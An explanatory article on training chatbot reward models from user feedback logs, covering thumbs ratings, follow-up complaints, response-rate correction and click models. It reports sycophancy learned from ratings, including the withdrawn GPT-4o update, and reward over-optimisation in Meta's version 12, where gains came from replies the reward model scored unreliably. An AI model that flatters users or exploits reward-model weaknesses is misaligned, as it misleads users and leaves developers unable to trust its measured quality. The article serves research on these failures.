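Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that came later. The thumbs-up model therefore rated wordy answers above clarifying questions, even though a question may have made the good answer possible. The partial return model has the same weakness.

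Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so the model could learn to reward flattery.

The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation. Suppose that 90% of ratings are positive for one use and 50% for another, with equally many ratings for each. A model that predicts ratings from the use alone has an average loss of 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a model that always predicts the overall rate of 70%. Its loss is lower even though it has learned nothing about which reply is better. Paired comparisons avoid this problem because both replies belong to the same conversation.

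The models also relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the chat. A user who is already enjoying a conversation may approve of the next reply almost regardless of what it says.

Nie and colleagues connect the bias towards flattery with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It also doesn't show whether flattery made satisfied users more likely to leave a rating or made the people who left one more likely to approve. Correcting for who leaves ratings would help only with the first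 effect.

Meta's version 12 failed in a different way. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was 43.7%. In a week-long randomised test with real users, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

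The researchers concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They now aim to keep the win rate below 65%, and they use the continuation and thumbs-up models only to help pick training examples from several candidate replies. They don't say how much these models contributed to version 12, so its failure is better evidence against optimising any reward model too hard than against thumbs data in particular. However, the user models' scores reportedly rose from version 7 to version 12, so they apparently gave no clear warning either.

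### Reading the next message

A user who writes again within ten minutes may be enjoying the conversation or correcting a mistake. Enjoyment is more likely with a social chatbot, but someone using a coding assistant may well be correcting a mistake. The content of the message can help tell which.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public chatbot logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. WildChat contains conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to GPT models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the site now called Arena. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback on the previous answer, and very little of it was praise.

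In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found much less feedback in 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. A language model classified 82% of the messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues drew their LMSYS sample from a set of conversations in which earlier researchers had already found feedback.

The definitions of feedback also differ. Liu and colleagues count a request for information missing from the answer as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of positive engagement. A message such as "What about the second step?" could therefore count as negative in one dataset and positive in the other. Automatic classification adds further errors. With Liu and colleagues' improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had labelled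 by hand, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

To see whether complaints help with training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to logged prompts and trained two small models to imitate those answers. The table shows the results with prompts from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer tasks from real users.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
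|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where the old one drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, the one that used the content of the complaints gave the best results on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. With prompts from LMSYS, it helped only one of the two models on the short questions. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

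Language models scored both benchmarks, and they may have missed some of the benefit. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by reversing a condition in a piece of code. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors when trying to improve the answers unaided, and 96% when it also saw a simulated user's correction. In the cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the error, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred that answer just 55% of the time.

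The same researchers tested 1,000 complaints from real conversations, and feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89%. These figures are less reliable because a language model rated whether each issue was resolved, and its ratings agreed poorly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An answer written with knowledge of a complaint will also tend to address it, whether or not this improves the answer for anyone else.

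That matters because many complaints are personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which was 48% of the total as classified by a language model. Training on all the feedback could teach a chatbot to apply one person's preferences to everyone.

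In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots on users' follow-up messages without sorting them into good and bad. Their method compares the probability the chatbot gave each word in its answer with the probability it would have given that word after seeing the user's next message. If a user who wanted only "yes" or "no" complains about a full sentence, the extra words are less likely once the chatbot has seen the complaint, and training makes them less likely even without it. After training on 14,000 conversations, the model Qwen3-8B improved on all five of the researchers' measures, including a rise from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A smaller model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts.

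This method doesn't require choosing a formula for how users rate answers. But it can't learn from conversations that ended after the first answer, so the researchers left out roughly 6,000 conversations from the original set of about 20,000.

### A reward model built from complaints

Peng and colleagues fitted a choice model to follow-up messages. They did not use the Bradley-Terry model, because their data contain no pairs. They sorted the messages into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded those that remained neutral. Their reward model estimates the chances that a reaction will be above levels 1, 2 and 3, and adds these chances to 1 to get a score. If the chances are 95%, 70% and 10%, the score is 2.75. The training treats the levels as ordered without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

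The larger of their two models scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can disregard an attractive style. Eight conventional reward models scored between 42% and 63%. But the larger model scored 62.5% on a test of human preferences between answers, slightly below the best conventional model's 64.6%. Complaints may reveal more about errors than about which of two acceptable answers people prefer, since someone whose code crashes has a clear reason to write back.

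The researchers also had to correct 572 of about 186,000 labels because users had complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. These few corrections had a large effect on the smaller model, even though it was meant to learn from users. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts that a chatbot should refuse, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts that a chatbot should answer.

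Praise can be misleading for the same reason. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked chatbots for complying with requests they should have refused.

Users may also be polite about failures. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models shop for simulated users and trained them each night on the attempts that a separate model judged successful from the users' reactions. One version of this judge classified warm thanks for a failed attempt as full approval, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night. The next version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups classified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%.

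Even the improved judge failed in a customer service test where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. In 80% of the attempts the judge accepted, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. Real customers may be less polite than simulated ones, but they often can't check an answer either. A better model of how satisfaction turns into ratings would not prevent these errors, because the customers really were satisfied.

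### Correcting for who responds

A developer who knew how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users were to respond could easily correct the ratings by dividing each count by its response rate. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. In the first example, 160 thumbs up at a response rate of 2% represent 8,000 satisfied users, and 200 thumbs down at 10% represent 2,000 dissatisfied ones, which gives the true satisfaction rate of 80%.

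The log contains only the counts, though, and very different situations can produce the same counts.

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 30% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

Each row gives 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down per 10,000 answers, so collecting more ratings would not show which row is right. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the problem as two equations with three unknowns.

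Their Bayesian method adds outside knowledge about how people respond. They sort conversations by topic and assume that, within each topic, about 7% of satisfied users respond and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with wide margins around both figures. They then estimate the share of users who are satisfied, without assuming much about that share in advance.

The researchers tested the Bayesian method on answers that GPT-4 had scored, about 62% of which counted as good, and simulated which users would respond. In the raw feedback, the share of good answers was 26%, and weighting by each topic's overall response rate raised the estimate to 38%. The Bayesian estimate was 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. The method's interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions with different simulated response rates. Four Bayesian models without the assumptions about response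 rates gave estimates from 30% to 85%.

The test conditions favoured the method. The simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from between 2% and 12%, so they averaged the 7% that the method assumed. Everyone who responded also rated the answer honestly and correctly, unlike Kongsilp's grateful customers. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the Bayesian correction increased the error from 2.5 percentage points for raw feedback to 12.5.

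For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating typical response rates from the counts of thumbs up and down, assuming that about half of users are satisfied. In the example, this gives the middle row of the table. For a single topic, using these rates to estimate satisfaction therefore gives 50% again, whatever the true figure is. The wide margins allow other values, but the data provide no evidence for one over another.

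They also describe a deployed system for which raw feedback implied a quality of 34%, compared with a "recovered" 83%. *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), which they cite for this, discloses an earlier version of the method and shares one of their authors. The word "recovered" suggests that the correction produced the 83%, in which case the figure is not evidence that the correction works. If the bias were the same for every topic, a gap this large would require dissatisfied users to be about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied users.

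### Click models in web search

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks. People click the first result more often partly because they are more likely to look at it. Researchers therefore developed click models, which separate attention from preference. In one of the simplest,

P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(user clicks, given a look).

Suppose 30% of searchers click a page when it is listed first and 12% click it when it is listed fourth. If the search engine switched the page's position at random, its appeal was the same in both places, so people must look at the fourth result only 40% as often as the first. Engineers can use that figure to adjust the click counts for other pages.

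The click model's formula resembles the one for thumbs ratings, but the chatbot problem is harder. The model assumes that the chance of a user looking at a search result depends only on its position, but the chance of a user rating a chatbot answer depends on the answer itself, since a terrible one may prompt a rating. A search engine can also show the same page in several positions to thousands of people, whereas most chatbot answers appear only once.

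The approach could still help with rating habits that depend on timing, such as giving a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. A developer could randomly vary the turn at which the rating buttons appear and measure how response rates change. Comparing early and late ratings in an existing log would not isolate the effect of timing, because the chatbot's answers also change as a conversation goes on.

### What logs can test

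Logs from a randomised trial can test whether a higher reward score leads to the behaviour a developer expects, as Meta's did for version 12. Data collected over a long period can also show whether fitted parameters still fit later data. Nie and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024. When annotators had chatted with the characters themselves, the model picked the preferred reply 61% of the time in its own batch of data and 50% of the time in the next, no better than chance. The drop may reflect a change in tastes, but the conversations and replies had probably changed too.

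Most logs can't be used to test the product rule or independence of irrelevant alternatives, because they don't record which options the user compared. An exception is when a user asks the chatbot to try again and sees two answers, but people mostly do this when they dislike the first answer, so these pairs aren't typical. Loss aversion is also hard to test, because nobody knows what each user expected.

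Asking randomly chosen users for a rating would make logs much more informative. With the 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down in the example, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 1.6% to 98%, depending on what the silent users thought. Suppose the developer instead shows a prominent request to a random sample, 60% of them answer, and 75% of those approve. Then the share is between 45%, if everyone who stayed silent was unhappy, and 85%, if they were all satisfied.

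Randomly varying how prominently the developer asks for feedback would narrow this further. James Heckman's method models the decision to respond together with the response itself. It works best when something affects whether people respond without affecting their opinion, and this random variation is a good candidate.

Suppose a small request to another random sample gets answers from 20% of users, 60% of whom approve. If the people who answer the small request would also have answered the prominent one, the prominent one adds another 40% of users. Their approval rate must be

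(0.60 × 0.75 − 0.20 × 0.60) / 0.40 = 82.5%.

In this case, users who are less likely to give feedback are more satisfied. If those who ignore both requests are equally satisfied, 78% of all users are satisfied. This estimate would be wrong if the prominent request annoyed people into giving lower ratings, so the developer should also check whether that request changes what they do next.

The developer could also show some of these users a second answer and ask which they prefer. Arena already collects such comparisons, but its visitors choose whether to vote. Comparisons from a random sample of a product's own users would have known options and a clear question, which ordinary logs lack. Researchers could also use them to test whether a model fitted to thumbs ratings predicts which of two answers those users choose.
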